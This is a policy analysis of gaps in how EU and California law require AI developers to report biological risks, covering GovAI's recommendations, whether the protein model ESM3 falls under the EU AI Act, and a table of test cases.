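Even the EU's more detailed rules leave gaps. In its October 2026 report, GovAI found that evaluations concentrate on ordinary public access and give less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as programmes for trusted researchers. It also found that regulators can see little of how developers respond to new biological findings. Of its nine recommendations, it gives priority to five areas:

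1. Evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes.
2. Set up processes for monitoring models after release, passing concerns to senior staff and reporting biological incidents.
3. Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse, including deliberate attempts to defeat them.
4. Link each capability threshold to a named response.
5. Report biological uplift in a standard format.

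Trusted access is rightly the first priority because a vetted scientist may use a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a report on the public version would provide little information about that risk. The second and fourth priorities would fill the largest gaps in the current rules, which are safeguard failures without harm and threshold crossings. The fifth would make it easier to compare companies, but only if they also agreed on baselines and on who counts as a novice.

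Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI also belongs to the consortium that the Commission hired to help monitor these threats, so it has a stake in the subject as well as expertise.

### The dispute over ESM3

Some developers of biological AI models may not have to report anything. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 takes partial information about a protein's sequence, structure and function and predicts the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an interface with safety filters.

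*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate models like ESM3 but currently does not. The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not settle whether performing many different tasks within protein biology is enough. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. Another gives models that handle text, audio, images or video as typical examples.

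The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Their main test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among those that fall outside the definition. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

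The smallest version, which anyone can download, may fail the computing test as well as the language test, so removing the language requirement might not be enough to cover it. Qureshi and colleagues report that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens (units of data). That number of operations looks too high for a model of its size. A common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, gives about 6.5 × 10^21. The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version.

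Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* sees a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act, which explicitly mentions biological sequences among the criteria for identifying systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 individually as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
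- The EU could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk.
- It could use other laws, such as export controls or its proposed Biotech Act.

Individual designation is the quickest option and looks the most proportionate, because most biological models pose no substantial risk and many come from academic groups that would struggle to produce a full Model Report. The evidence against ESM3 is too limited for the Commission to justify designating it. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of seven steps towards an attack easier, but they based this on their reading of its documentation and did not measure uplift.

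US state laws do not fill the gap. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, and even the higher figure for ESM3's training is about a hundredth of that.

### Which test cases would trigger a report

In this table, a model like ESM3 makes the immune escape prediction. The other cases involve a general-purpose model that both laws cover. The answers are interpretations of the laws' wording. New York's rules would probably lead to much the same answers as California's.

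| Test case | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | No incident, though related test results may appear in the Model Report | No, because the facts are public |
| Routine procedure | Relevant test results go in the Model Report; an incident report only if serious harm follows | An incident report only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon and catastrophic harm followed |
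| Immune escape | Probably not, unless the Commission designates the model | No, because the model used too little computation |
| Toxin | Relevant test results go in the Model Report; a death requires a report within 10 days | A published summary if the developer assessed the risk as catastrophic; an incident report only for harm on that scale |
| Laboratory error | A report within 10 days for a death, or 15 for serious harm to health or the environment | Only if someone is hurt and the error counts as loss of control |

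The immune escape case is the most troubling result because biosecurity specialists rank that ability among the most dangerous. If a covered chatbot made the same prediction during testing, the result could belong in a Model Report. Whether officials learned of the prediction would therefore depend on the type of model that made it.

The laboratory error shows an advantage of defining incidents by harm. The developers' thresholds leave out accidents, but the EU Code covers serious harm that a model causes directly or indirectly, whether or not anyone intended it. An escape from the laboratory that hurt nobody might still count as a near miss. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and the term may not cover an AI agent that follows its instructions but mishandles a sample.

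The laboratory would usually discover the error first. It might have to tell biosafety officials, but the AI developer might learn of the accident only if the laboratory chose to report it to them. Until then, the developer's reporting period under the EU Code would not begin.
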